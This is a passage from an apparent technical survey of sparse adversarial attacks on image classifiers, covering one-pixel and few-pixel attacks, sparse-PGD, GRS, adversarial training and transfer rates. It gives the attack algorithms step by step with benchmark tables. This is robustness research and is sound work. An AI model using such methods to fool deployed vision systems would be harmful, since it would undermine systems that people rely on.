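The new DE run fooled AlexNet on 154 of the 1,000 pictures, or 15.4%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 18%. This supports the final 2017 figure of 16.04% and makes the earlier 41.22% look far too high. As in the 2017 test, pictures that AlexNet already misclassified can't have counted as successes, or the rate would have been far higher. The attack worked less often on the two newer networks, but it also had only a quarter of the queries there. More queries would probably have added few successes, since half of the successful DE searches needed no more than about 500 queries.

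The results agree, but Roith and colleagues did not replicate the 2017 attack exactly. They used DE from Nevergrad, an optimisation library, and their formula adds a value to the pixel's existing colour instead of replacing it. Their successful searches were also much shorter, probably because the 2017 search continued after the label had changed.

CBO and DE succeeded about equally often, differing by one to four pictures in 1,000, but CBO's median query count on AlexNet was less than half of DE's. The (1+1) strategy used even fewer queries because it succeeded mainly on the easiest pictures. NES and consensus hopping did badly, possibly because of their settings. They sampled positions with a spread of 0.001 of the picture's width, about a fifth of a pixel, so nearly all their samples would have tested the starting pixel.

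### Sparse-RS: swapping pixels at random

Most newer attacks allow between 5 and 100 pixels. In 2022, Croce and Hein, with three co-authors, published Sparse-RS, a score-based random search that works with a fixed budget of $k$ pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes how it works:

1. Change $k$ random pixels, giving each one a random choice of the eight extreme colours that CornerSearch uses.
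2. Restore some of these pixels, chosen at random, and change the same number of other pixels to random extreme colours.
3. Query the network. Keep the new set if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat from step 2, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Step 3 uses the margin as the loss for ordinary networks and the logarithm of the true class's probability for networks trained to resist attacks. Both fall as the network's confidence in the right answer drops.

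In tests on trained networks, the search starts by swapping 80% of the changed pixels, then halves that percentage at fixed points. With a budget of 20 pixels, it first swaps 16, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Large swaps let it try very different sets of pixels early on. Later, when most of the set is useful, a large swap would probably remove more useful pixels than it added.

Sparse-RS keeps one current set of pixels, rather than a population like DE's, and tests one alternative to it per query. It also skips CornerSearch's exhaustive scan, which takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image.

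*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) compared Sparse-RS and CornerSearch on CIFAR-10, allowing each attack to change up to 20 pixels. On an ordinary network, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% and CornerSearch reduced it to 1.2%. On ten networks trained against dense changes, robust accuracy was between 6.1% and 25.0% under Sparse-RS, and between 26.7% and 43.8% under CornerSearch. Sparse-RS is usually allowed 10,000 queries per picture in such studies, not much more than CornerSearch uses for its scan. Zhong and Liu tuned Sparse-RS's settings. They tested CornerSearch on only 1,000 pictures because it was so slow, but the gap is too large for the sample size to explain.

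### Evolution with labels alone

Sparse-RS can't run if the network returns only a label, because it needs the network's scores to check whether a swap lowered the loss. SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack by Vo and colleagues, works in this harder setting. It needs a starting image that the network already assigns to a different class from the image being attacked. For a targeted attack, this can be any photograph of the target class.

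Each candidate is a mask with a 1 or a 0 for every pixel. A 1 takes the pixel from the starting picture and a 0 takes it from the original. In a four-pixel picture, the mask 1010 takes the first and third pixels from the starting picture. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the search's criterion as the L0 count, or number of changed pixels, among pictures that still have the wrong label. A mask that brings back the correct label is therefore useless, however few pixels it changes. Because the fitness is a pixel count, the search can rank candidates without using any probabilities.

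The pointwise attack solves the same problem by undoing changes one at a time. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, pointed out that undoing many changes at once saves queries at the start, when most of them are unnecessary, but later usually brings back the correct label. Their attack therefore adjusts how many changes it undoes at a time.

RLGPA divides the remaining changes into groups that each hold about 0.2% of them, or sometimes half or twice that share. It restores one group to its original values, queries the network and undoes the restoration if the correct label returns. After at most 32 tests, it divides the remaining changes into new groups. At the start of an attack on an ImageNet picture, a group can contain about 300 colour values. Once fewer than 500 changes remain, a standard group contains only one change.

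The attack can test groups in three orders: smallest changes first, largest changes first, or a "memory" order. For the memory order, the attack scores each value by how often restoring it has succeeded and failed. Restored values never change again, so the remaining values have only failures on record. In practice, the attack therefore tests the values with the fewest failures first. A small neural network chooses the order and group size using reinforcement learning, learning from the reductions its earlier choices achieved.

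Zhou and colleagues report the percentage of individual colour values changed, not the percentage of pixels. The table gives their medians as numbers of values. Each pixel has three colour values, so the number of changed pixels may be as low as a third of each figure.

| Pictures and goal | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 500 | 18 | 66 | 8 |
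| CIFAR-10, chosen wrong label | 1,000 | 1,300 | 65 | 267 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen wrong label | 2,000 | 690 | 56 | 26 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 5,000 | 240 | 350 | 60 |
| ImageNet, chosen wrong label | 20,000 | 99,000 | 1,050 | 510 |

RLGPA changed the fewest values with the full query budgets, but SparseEvo did much better on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks limited to 1,000 queries. The pointwise attack beat SparseEvo when any wrong label counted as a success, but it was almost useless when the attacker chose the label.

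The ImageNet medians come from ResNet50, a convolutional network. Zhou and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They counted a targeted attack as a success if it changed no more than 0.5% of the colour values, about 750. With 20,000 queries, RLGPA succeeded on 75.5% of pictures against ResNet50 and 73.0% against the transformer, while SparseEvo succeeded on 29.0% and 15.5%. With 2,000 queries and any wrong label allowed, SparseEvo did better against the transformer, succeeding on 74.0% of pictures compared with 51.5% for RLGPA.

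RLGPA depends on carrying what it has learned from one picture to the next. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test with 2,000 queries per picture, the median number of changed values was 24.5 when the learning carried over and 122.5 when it started afresh for each picture. The planning network begins to learn only after 128 decisions, and most attacks on a single picture end before that. An attacker with one picture and an untrained planner might therefore do worse than with SparseEvo, whose median in the main comparison was 56.

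But in the same test, replacing the planner with a fixed rule that always used the memory order and the standard group size gave a median of 25.5, and the difference from 24.5 with the planner could easily be due to chance. Keeping the groups fixed had a much larger effect, raising the median to 128. Most of RLGPA's advantage over SparseEvo therefore seems to come from how it restores changes rather than from reinforcement learning.

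### How sparse-PGD uses gradients

An attacker who can see inside the network can use gradients to guide the choice of pixels and colours. The standard gradient attack for dense changes, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, then moves the picture back within the allowed amount of change. PGD works poorly under a pixel budget because a pixel is either changed or not, so there is no intermediate state for a small step to reach.

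Zhong and Liu's attack, sparse-PGD, deals with this by splitting the change into two parts,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask with $k$ ones, and $\odot$ means that the attack multiplies them pixel by pixel. Behind the mask is a list of continuous scores, one per pixel, and the mask selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. In each iteration, the attack uses gradients to adjust both the colours and the scores.

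Suppose sparse-PGD can change two of five pixels, whose scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. It changes the first and third. If the next step raises the fourth score to 0.65, the mask stays the same, but if it raises it to 0.8, the fourth pixel replaces the third. Many small steps can pass without changing the mask, so the search can get stuck. When the mask has stayed the same for three iterations without success, sparse-PGD gives all the pixels new random scores.

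Sparse-PGD comes in two versions. The projected version adjusts the colours of only the $k$ selected pixels, which are the only ones changed in the network's input. The unprojected version adjusts the colours of all pixels, so a pixel selected later should already have a harmful colour. Neither version is stronger on every network. Zhong and Liu also measured how well sparse-PGD's images transfer to other networks.

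### Sparse-AutoAttack

A network that resists one attack may fail against another, so Zhong and Liu combined three attacks into sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations, and does not include DE. A picture goes to the next attack only if the previous one failed, and counts towards robust accuracy only if all three fail.

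Sparse-AutoAttack has become the usual standard for measuring robustness to changes in a few pixels, but it requires a lot of computation. Computing a gradient takes about twice as long as running the network forwards, so 10,000 iterations of sparse-PGD take as long as 30,000 queries. An image on which all three of its attacks fail takes the equivalent of 70,000 queries.

The three attacks are weak against different networks. On XCiT-S12, an ImageNet network, with 50 pixels allowed, sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS, leaving a robust accuracy of 30.5% compared with 40.3%. On some networks trained against sparse attacks, Sparse-RS was stronger by an even larger margin.

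### Proposing a change and accepting it

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains these differences by treating both kinds of attack as local searches, which repeatedly propose a new set of changed pixels and colours and decide whether to replace the current set with it. Sparse-RS generates proposals without using the gradient and accepts only those that improve on the current set. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to generate proposals and accepts all of them, including those that make the picture less adversarial.

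An example from the paper shows why the acceptance rule matters. Suppose that 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, so changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful and the attack accepts every proposal, each new set has at most about one chance in 70 million of containing enough helpful pixels to succeed.

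Suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. It can then collect the helpful pixels one by one. Starting from none, it needs about 20 steps on average to find the first and, after finding the ninth, about 45 more to find the tenth. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps. Both searches choose pixels at random, and the only difference is that the second keeps the helpful pixels it has already found.

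Real networks don't fit these assumptions exactly, and sparse-PGD's gradients usually carry some information, so the 70 million figure describes its worst case. The assumption that effects add up is reasonable for a single swap. On all 17 networks in the study, the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another closely predicted the effect of swapping them, with correlations of 0.95 or more. This does not show that the effects of ten or twenty pixels add up equally well.

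Replacing a pixel's colour is a large enough change that the gradient can give the wrong sign for its effect on the margin. On an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained against dense changes, the gradients predicted that changing one of the most promising 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average. When the researchers changed those pixels one at a time, the margin rose by 0.020.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

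The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches. It swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to choose the swaps:

- It favours new pixels with promising gradients, but only slightly. A pixel whose predicted effect is four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to enter as an average one.
- It follows the gradient more closely when choosing which pixels to restore. Here one standard deviation is enough to make a pixel 2.7 times as likely to leave.
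- It sets each of a new pixel's colour values to 0 or 255, whichever the gradient favours.
- It does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of other pixels to try.

The gradient is more useful for choosing a pixel's colour than for choosing which pixel to change. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense changes, the colour indicated by the gradient was the most harmful of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, the gradient also worked well for choosing which pixels to restore, as it ranked existing changes by their usefulness much more accurately than new ones.

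Accepting only improvements had by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet networks. In an earlier version of GRS, giving new pixels random extreme colours raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.5 points in the same five CIFAR-10 tests.

### Results at 5, 10, 20 and 50 pixels

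The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sparse-PGD column gives the result of the stronger version for each network. "Ordinary" networks had no special training, and the others were trained to resist dense changes.

| Pictures and network | Pixel budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
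| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 | 5 | 52.8% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 | 10 | 31.3% | 24.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
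| ImageNet, trained XCiT-S12 | 20 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet, trained XCiT-S12 | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

(For the trained ResNet-18 at 5 and 10 pixels, the GRS figures come from the earlier version of the attack.)

Changing ten pixels, or 1% of the image, is enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every test image. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels, only 0.1% of the image, leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of about 3%. Training against dense perturbations helps considerably when the attacker can change five pixels, but much less at 20.

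GRS was significantly stronger than the full sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in eight of 18 combinations of network and budget, and it was stronger or within one point in 17. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained against dense changes measured by L2 distance, where GRS left 6.4% accuracy and the ensemble left 4.7%. A full GRS run uses the equivalent of 30,000 queries, less than half the ensemble's maximum. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 pictures, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for running all three of the ensemble's attacks on every picture.

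Minimum-norm attacks do poorly in this kind of test. With five pixels allowed, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept a robust accuracy of 26.7% against sigma-zero, more than four times its accuracy against sparse-AutoAttack. This may be partly because sigma-zero minimises the number of changed colour values rather than pixels. By that measure, changing one value in each of six pixels is a smaller change (six values) than changing all three values in three pixels (nine values), but only the second stays within a five-pixel budget.

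Even a picture that survives sparse-AutoAttack may have an adversarial example within the budget. On the trained ResNet-18 with 20 pixels allowed, 6.3% of pictures survived sparse-AutoAttack, 4.6% survived GRS, and 3.8% survived both. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. Zhong and Liu used sparse-PGD for this, shortened to 20 iterations because the attack has to run on every training batch. They switched randomly between its two versions and waited for ten unchanged iterations, instead of three, before restarting the scores. They also used a larger pixel budget in training than in testing. The networks in the GRS study had trained with a budget of 120 pixels, nearly 12% of a CIFAR-10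 picture.

They trained one network in the standard way (sAT) and another with TRADES, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for the original and altered pictures (sTRADES). The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when the attack may change up to 20 pixels. The third row shows a network trained with TRADES and PGD₀, Croce and Hein's older gradient attack.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
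|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against dense changes | 87.4% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| TRADES with PGD₀ | 90.0% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training with sparse-PGD produced by far the most robust networks. The sTRADES network kept most of its accuracy under attack and was only about four points less accurate than the ordinary network on unperturbed images.

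The table also shows that testing a network only with the attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. Under sparse-PGD alone, sAT has a robust accuracy of 75.3%, over twice the figure under Sparse-RS. On both of these networks, pixels with promising gradients tended to be less harmful than others, so following the gradient led sparse-PGD away from the pixels that worked. Similarly, the network trained with PGD₀ had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under PGD₀ but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS.

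On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, GRS lowered robust accuracy further, to 34.8% for sAT and 58.0% for sTRADES, compared with 35.2% and 61.3% under sparse-AutoAttack. Only the sTRADES difference is too large to be due to chance. It is hard to explain, because the gradient measurements for sTRADES gave no reason to expect GRS to beat Sparse-RS, and the paper does not resolve the question.

sAT protects less well as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels. Under sparse-AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 72.9% at 5 pixels, 59.2% at 10, 35.2% at 20 and 19.5% at 30, even though the network had trained against changes to 120 pixels. This may be partly because the attack used in training was weak, with only 20 iterations.

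### Where differential evolution is still used

Dong and colleagues' survey credits the one-pixel attack with introducing DE to this problem, but it is the only DE method among the eight representative evolutionary attacks they compare. The rest use other evolutionary methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine parts of existing candidates, and evolution strategies, which sample new candidates around promising ones. The survey describes a general shift towards attacks, such as SparseEvo, that need fewer queries and less information from the network.

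In one newer use of DE that the survey mentions, researchers find many one-pixel adversarial examples in different parts of a picture to map where a network is vulnerable. A population suits this task because the researchers want varied examples, not only the strongest one.

For budgets of five pixels or more, the GRS study compared its attack with sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and several others, but not with DE, so its results don't show how DE would compare with the current standard. For one pixel, CornerSearch's scan takes less computation than DE on small pictures but not on full-size photographs. On full-size photographs, Roith and colleagues found no search that succeeded clearly more often than DE.

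## Transfer measurements for sparse perturbations, 2018 to 2026

Researchers usually test sparse attacks only on the network under attack. In a few studies, they also tested the altered pictures, which usually had about 100 or more changed pixels, on a second network. They reported transfer rates from about 1% to nearly 100%, but they did not all measure the same thing. A high rate may also simply mean that the second network is easy to fool.

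### SparseFool and the one-pixel attack

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, described a white-box attack that treats the decision boundary near a picture as flat:

1. Run DeepFool, an older gradient attack, to find a small dense change that just takes the picture across the boundary.
2. At the crossing point, use the gradients to measure how strongly each colour value pushes the picture towards the wrong class.
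3. Return to the picture and change the most influential value by just enough to reach the boundary. If it hits 0 or 255 first, leave it there and move on to the next most influential value.
4. Check the label. If it is still correct, the boundary was not flat enough, so repeat from step 1 with the altered picture.

Suppose the margin is 12, and the two most influential values lower it by 0.05 and 0.03 per level. The first would have to move 240 levels to remove the margin alone, but it can move only 200, which lowers the margin to 2. Moving the second by 67 levels then takes the margin just below zero. The attack changes two colour values, which may belong to one pixel or to two.

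A version of the attack without the limits in step 3 fooled VGG16 on almost every ImageNet picture by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. When Modas and colleagues clipped those pictures to valid colours, the fooling rate fell to 13%.

"SparseFool: a few pixels make a big difference" compares SparseFool with the saliency map attack and the one-pixel attack. The one-pixel attack started with a budget of one pixel, which was raised until the attack succeeded. This took so long that only 100 samples were tested. The table gives median pixel counts, converted from percentages, and average times per image.

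| Pictures and network | SparseFool | One-pixel attack, rising budget | Saliency map attack | SparseFool time | One-pixel attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 13 | 74 | 38 | 0.14 s | 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 | 1.5 | 23 | 0.34 s | 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 | 2 | 40 | 0.69 s | 167 s |

On CIFAR-10, differential evolution needed far fewer pixels than SparseFool but took hundreds of times as long. If 1.5 pixels is the median for 100 images, half of them could be fooled by changing one pixel, compared with the 31.40% success rate that Su and colleagues reported for VGG16. Differential evolution did badly on MNIST, where a candidate with 74 greyscale pixels has 222 numbers, probably too many for the search to tune well.

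Modas and colleagues had now made few-pixel examples with DE on two CIFAR-10 networks, but their transfer test used only SparseFool's pictures.

### SparseFool's transfer rates and random pixels

For that test, they attacked 4,000 ImageNet pictures on each of three networks and tested the altered pictures on the other two. SparseFool fooled its source network every time, so the error rate and the transfer rate are the same. They counted a network as fooled if its label for a picture changed, which should exclude mistakes it was already making. The low rates support this, since DenseNet-161 mislabels about 22% of unaltered pictures, but only 8.2% of the pictures made on VGG16 counted as fooling it.

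They had also tested random changes, to show that SparseFool chooses its pixels well. For each network, they set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, changing as many as SparseFool typically needed on that network. This test also shows how fragile each receiving network is. The pixel counts below assume 224×224-pixel images.

| Source | Receiving network | Pixels changed | Transfer rate | Random changes on the receiving network | Random rate, scaled to the same pixel count |
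|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-101 | 90 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| VGG16 | DenseNet-161 | 90 | 8.2% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG16 | 115 | 25.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | 115 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG16 | 146 | 28.2% | 18.2% | 29.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-101 | 146 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 16.6% |

In three of the six cases, random changes fooled the receiving network more often than SparseFool's pictures did, and in those three the random test changed more pixels than SparseFool. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that the random rate rises in proportion to the number of pixels. For example, random changes matched to SparseFool's median of 90 pixels fooled VGG16 on 18.2% of pictures, so changing 146 pixels should fool it on about 29.3%. SparseFool's pictures from DenseNet-161, with 146 pixels changed, fooled VGG16 on 28.2%.

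All six transfer rates are within about two percentage points of the scaled random rates. On this evidence, SparseFool's images fooled other networks about as often as the same amount of random noise would have.

The adjustment is rough because the random test chose values separately in each colour channel, so it may have changed more pixels than SparseFool did. The random test also used a fixed count, while SparseFool's count varies by picture. Repeating the random test with the source's exact pixel count on each picture would settle the question.

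The pixel counts and VGG16's fragility are enough to explain the pattern in the rates, but Modas and colleagues read the results differently. They concluded that SparseFool exploits some information the networks share, although its changes mostly depend on the network, and that examples transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones. They also saw that the changes tended to fall on important areas, such as an animal's head, in every network, and shared information may explain those positions.

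### A generator trained to make sparse examples

In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to improve these rates. They argued that existing attacks overfit because they follow one network's gradients on one picture. They instead trained a generator, a second neural network, on the whole ImageNet training set to alter pictures. Once trained, it processes each picture in a single pass of about 6 milliseconds, without querying the receiving network.

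The generator outputs a proposed colour change and a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The attack applies the change only where the score is above 0.5.

The cut-off at 0.5 makes training difficult because a small change in a score usually doesn't change the picture and so produces no gradient. He and colleagues therefore give each score a 50% chance of being rounded to 0 or 1 during training, and pass gradients only through the unrounded scores. The training loss combines the source network's margin, a penalty on the number of selected pixels and a penalty on scores far from both 0 and 1. The generator trained without rounding fooled ResNet-50 on 29.06% of pictures, compared with 63.76% for the one trained with it, while changing nearly the same number of pixels.

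The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the source model. GreedyFool, one of the attacks compared, adds pixels one at a time and then removes any that aren't needed. Like Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, it has a setting, κ, that controls how far past the decision boundary the perturbed image should go. The pixel counts are averages, converted from percentages of a 299×299 image.

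| Attack | Pixels | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, standard | 98 | 100% | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
| SparseFool, standard | 232 | 99.90% | 7.34% | 14.24% | 5.04% |
| SparseFool, more pixels | 465 | 100% | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| PGD₀ | 501 | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 599 | 100% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
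| Generator | 411 | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

He et al. mainly compare the generator with GreedyFool. On ResNet-50, GreedyFool reached a success rate of 15.09% by changing 0.67% of the pixels (roughly 600), while the generator reached 63.76% by changing 0.46% (roughly 410). PGD₀ is a stronger comparison for ResNet-50 because it reached 21.95% with fewer pixels than GreedyFool, but the generator's rate is still almost three times as high.

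GreedyFool transferred better when it changed more pixels. Its standard version, which stops at the decision boundary, changed about 98 pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 2.16% of pictures. Continuing to a confidence of κ = 15 changed six times as many pixels and fooled ResNet-50 seven times as often. As in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, confidence and the size of the change rose together.

The generator's pictures fooled VGG16 on 85.94% of attempts but their source model on only 61.24%, so VGG16 must be easier to fool with this kind of change. The number of pixels doesn't fully explain this, because GreedyFool changed 599 pixels and fooled VGG16 on only 26.37% of pictures. The generator must have found positions or colours that are especially effective against VGG16. The study did not test random changes to the same number of pixels, so it is unclear how much of the generator's rate comes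 from VGG16's general fragility.

These are error rates over all the pictures, including the many that did not fool the source model, Inception-v3, so they only set limits on the transfer rates. If 61.24% of pictures fooled Inception-v3 and 85.94% fooled VGG16, at least 47.18% must have fooled both, so the transfer rate to VGG16 is between 77% and 100%. The same calculation gives 41% to 100% for ResNet-50 and 12% to 75% for DenseNet-161.

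Another test suggests that training on many pictures is only part of the reason for the high rates. When He and colleagues trained a separate generator for each test picture, changing about 420 pixels, the altered pictures fooled Inception-v3 more often (87.07%) and ResNet-50 less often (43.97%), which supports their argument about overfitting. But 43.97% is still well above the gradient attacks' rates. Since each generator was trained on only one picture, some of the improvement must come from the generator's design or from how they trained it.

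Transfer rates also varied widely with the target model. With ResNet-50 as the source and 224×224 pictures, the generator changed about 296 pixels and fooled VGG16 on 85.96% of pictures and DenseNet-161 on 60.18%, but Inception-v3 on only 25.90%. GreedyFool fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often, on 29.12% of pictures, but changed about 376 pixels. He and colleagues suggested that the different picture sizes might explain the lower rates on Inception-v3.

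In targeted attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, the generator succeeded on 10.38% of images when the target was "bubble" but on 0.10% when it was "vulture". GreedyFool succeeded on 0.10% and 0%, respectively.

He and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to at most 10 levels. Under this limit, the generator's transfer rate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 rose from 32.82% with about 7,100 changed pixels to 86.84% with about 35,100. Two dense generators, which changed nearly every pixel under the same limit, reached 82.42% and 88.96%. A sparse change can therefore transfer about as well as a dense one, but in this test it had to cover 39% of the picture.

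He and colleagues compared their generator only with white-box attacks. They mention the one-pixel attack, the pointwise attack, CornerSearch and Sparse-RS as earlier work, but did not test whether images from those attacks transfer. The results therefore don't show whether the generator's images transfer better than those from a query-based search that changes the same number of pixels.

### One change for every picture

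Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues (2020) described DEceit in *One Sparse Perturbation to Fool them All, almost Always!* It uses differential evolution to search for a sparse universal perturbation that makes a network mislabel as many images as possible.

Each candidate lists the position and colour of each pixel, as in the one-pixel attack, so ten pixels take 50 numbers. A candidate's fitness is the number of pictures the network mislabels when the change is applied, so the search needs only labels. The search uses 50 candidates and 50 generations.

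Ghosh and colleagues modified DE to handle longer candidates. The scale factor $F$ switches at random between 0.5 and 2, which mixes short and long steps. Each child starts from either a random candidate or the best one so far. If a child scores worse than its parent, that parent's next child uses the other starting point. The search also averages each child with its parent before comparing them.

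The modifications seem to help. With ten pixels and changes of up to 128 levels, ordinary DE made VGG16 mislabel 39.22% of ImageNet pictures, and DEceit 46.79%. Randomly changing 200 pixels gave 35.14%. But these rates may include pictures that VGG16 mislabels without any change, because the fitness function compares the network's output with the true label. In Modas and colleagues' tests, VGG16 mislabeled about 28% of unchanged pictures. If the two studies are comparable and DEceit's rate includes such errors, its ten-pixel changes flipped only about a quarter of the correct answers.

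The table shows each network's error rate under direct attack by DEceit, followed by the figures Ghosh and colleagues call "transferability". In their transfer results, "Inception" may mean GoogLeNet or Inception V3. The direct rates in the table are for Inception V3, and GoogLeNet's are at most about two percentage points higher.

| Pixels changed | Largest change | VGG16, direct | Inception, direct | VGG16 to Inception | Inception to VGG16 |
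|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 levels | 46.79% | 44.23% | 99.98% | 96.79% |
| 5,000 | 10 levels | 65.66% | 59.55% | 99.84% | 95.83% |
| 50,176 (all) | 10 levels | 83.96% | 83.03% | 99.14% | 95.21% |

The 99.98% figure is unlikely to mean that ten pixels are enough for almost perfect transfer. It can't be an error rate over all pictures, since the same ten pixels fooled VGG16 itself on fewer than half. It is also unlikely to be an ordinary transfer rate, meaning the share of pictures that fooled VGG16 and also fooled Inception. If it were, Inception would have mislabelled at least 46.78% of all pictures, which is more than the 44.23% DEceit achieved by searching for a change against Inception directly.

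The percentages would make more sense if Ghosh and colleagues had divided the receiving network's error rate by the rate that a direct attack achieved on it. A figure of 99.98% would then mean that changes made for VGG16 fooled Inception on about 44.22% of pictures, compared with 44.23% for changes made for Inception itself. But random changes would also score highly on this scale. Changing 200 random pixels made Inception mislabel 34.22% of pictures, which would score 77%. Unaltered pictures would score about 51%, based on the 22.6% error rate that Modas and colleagues' results imply for Inception-v3.

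The smallest perturbation for which DEceit reports transfer changed ten pixels, and the paper's abstract emphasises a version that changed about 5,000. Neither result is good evidence that sparse changes transfer almost perfectly, because the paper's measure is unclear and much of the error may be unrelated to the source network.

Ghosh and colleagues also used DEceit to attack individual pictures by changing one pixel in each. They reported a success rate of 46.12% on 2,000 pictures that Inception V3 had classified correctly. Roith and colleagues later found a rate of 7.1% for DE on the same type of network. Ghosh and colleagues did not report whether their one-pixel images transferred to other networks.

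### Dense evolutionary attacks

Transfer rates have been reported for some evolutionary attacks that change every pixel. In *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020), Lin, Xu and colleagues used differential evolution to decide whether to raise or lower each colour value. Each candidate is a grid of +1s and −1s the size of the picture, and the search keeps the grids that lower the margin most. The attack applies the best grid as a small step, then starts another round from the altered picture, reusing the best fifth of the candidates.

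The transfer test covered the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16, the three types of network that Su and colleagues had attacked on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were made on a smaller network with an accuracy of 84%. The test started with 100 pictures and excluded those the smaller network already misclassified.

| Attack on the source | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
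|---|---|---|---|
| DE, dense | 21.5% | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| ZOO (estimates gradients from queries) | 11.8% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 12.9% | 8.2% | 16.5% |
| MI-FGSM (iterated fast gradient) | 26.8% | 19.4% | 31.6% |

DE's largest change averaged 0.034 on CIFAR-10, or about 9 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The rates for ZOO and for Carlini and Wagner's attack correspond to whole numbers out of 85 pictures. With a sample of that size, a rate of 21.5% has a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 31%, so most of the differences between DE and the other attacks could be due to chance.

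On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues made examples on VGG16 and tested them on Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. DE's transfer rates were 28.8% on Inception-v3 and 30.1% on ResNet-101, which correspond to 21 and 22 of its 73 successful examples. ZOO's examples fooled each network 27 times out of 73. MI-FGSM's rates were much lower than DE's, at 11.0% and 12.3%, but its changes were also far smaller. The largest change in each example averaged 0.003 for MI-FGSM and 0.025 for DE.

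Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, measured the effect of size more directly. Their QuEry Attack uses a genetic algorithm rather than differential evolution. It starts from images covered in random vertical stripes one pixel wide, swaps parts between them and adds square patches of colour. They tested transfer on 200 ImageNet images that both the source and target networks classified correctly, so existing misclassifications do not inflate the transfer rates.

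| Largest change to a colour value | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
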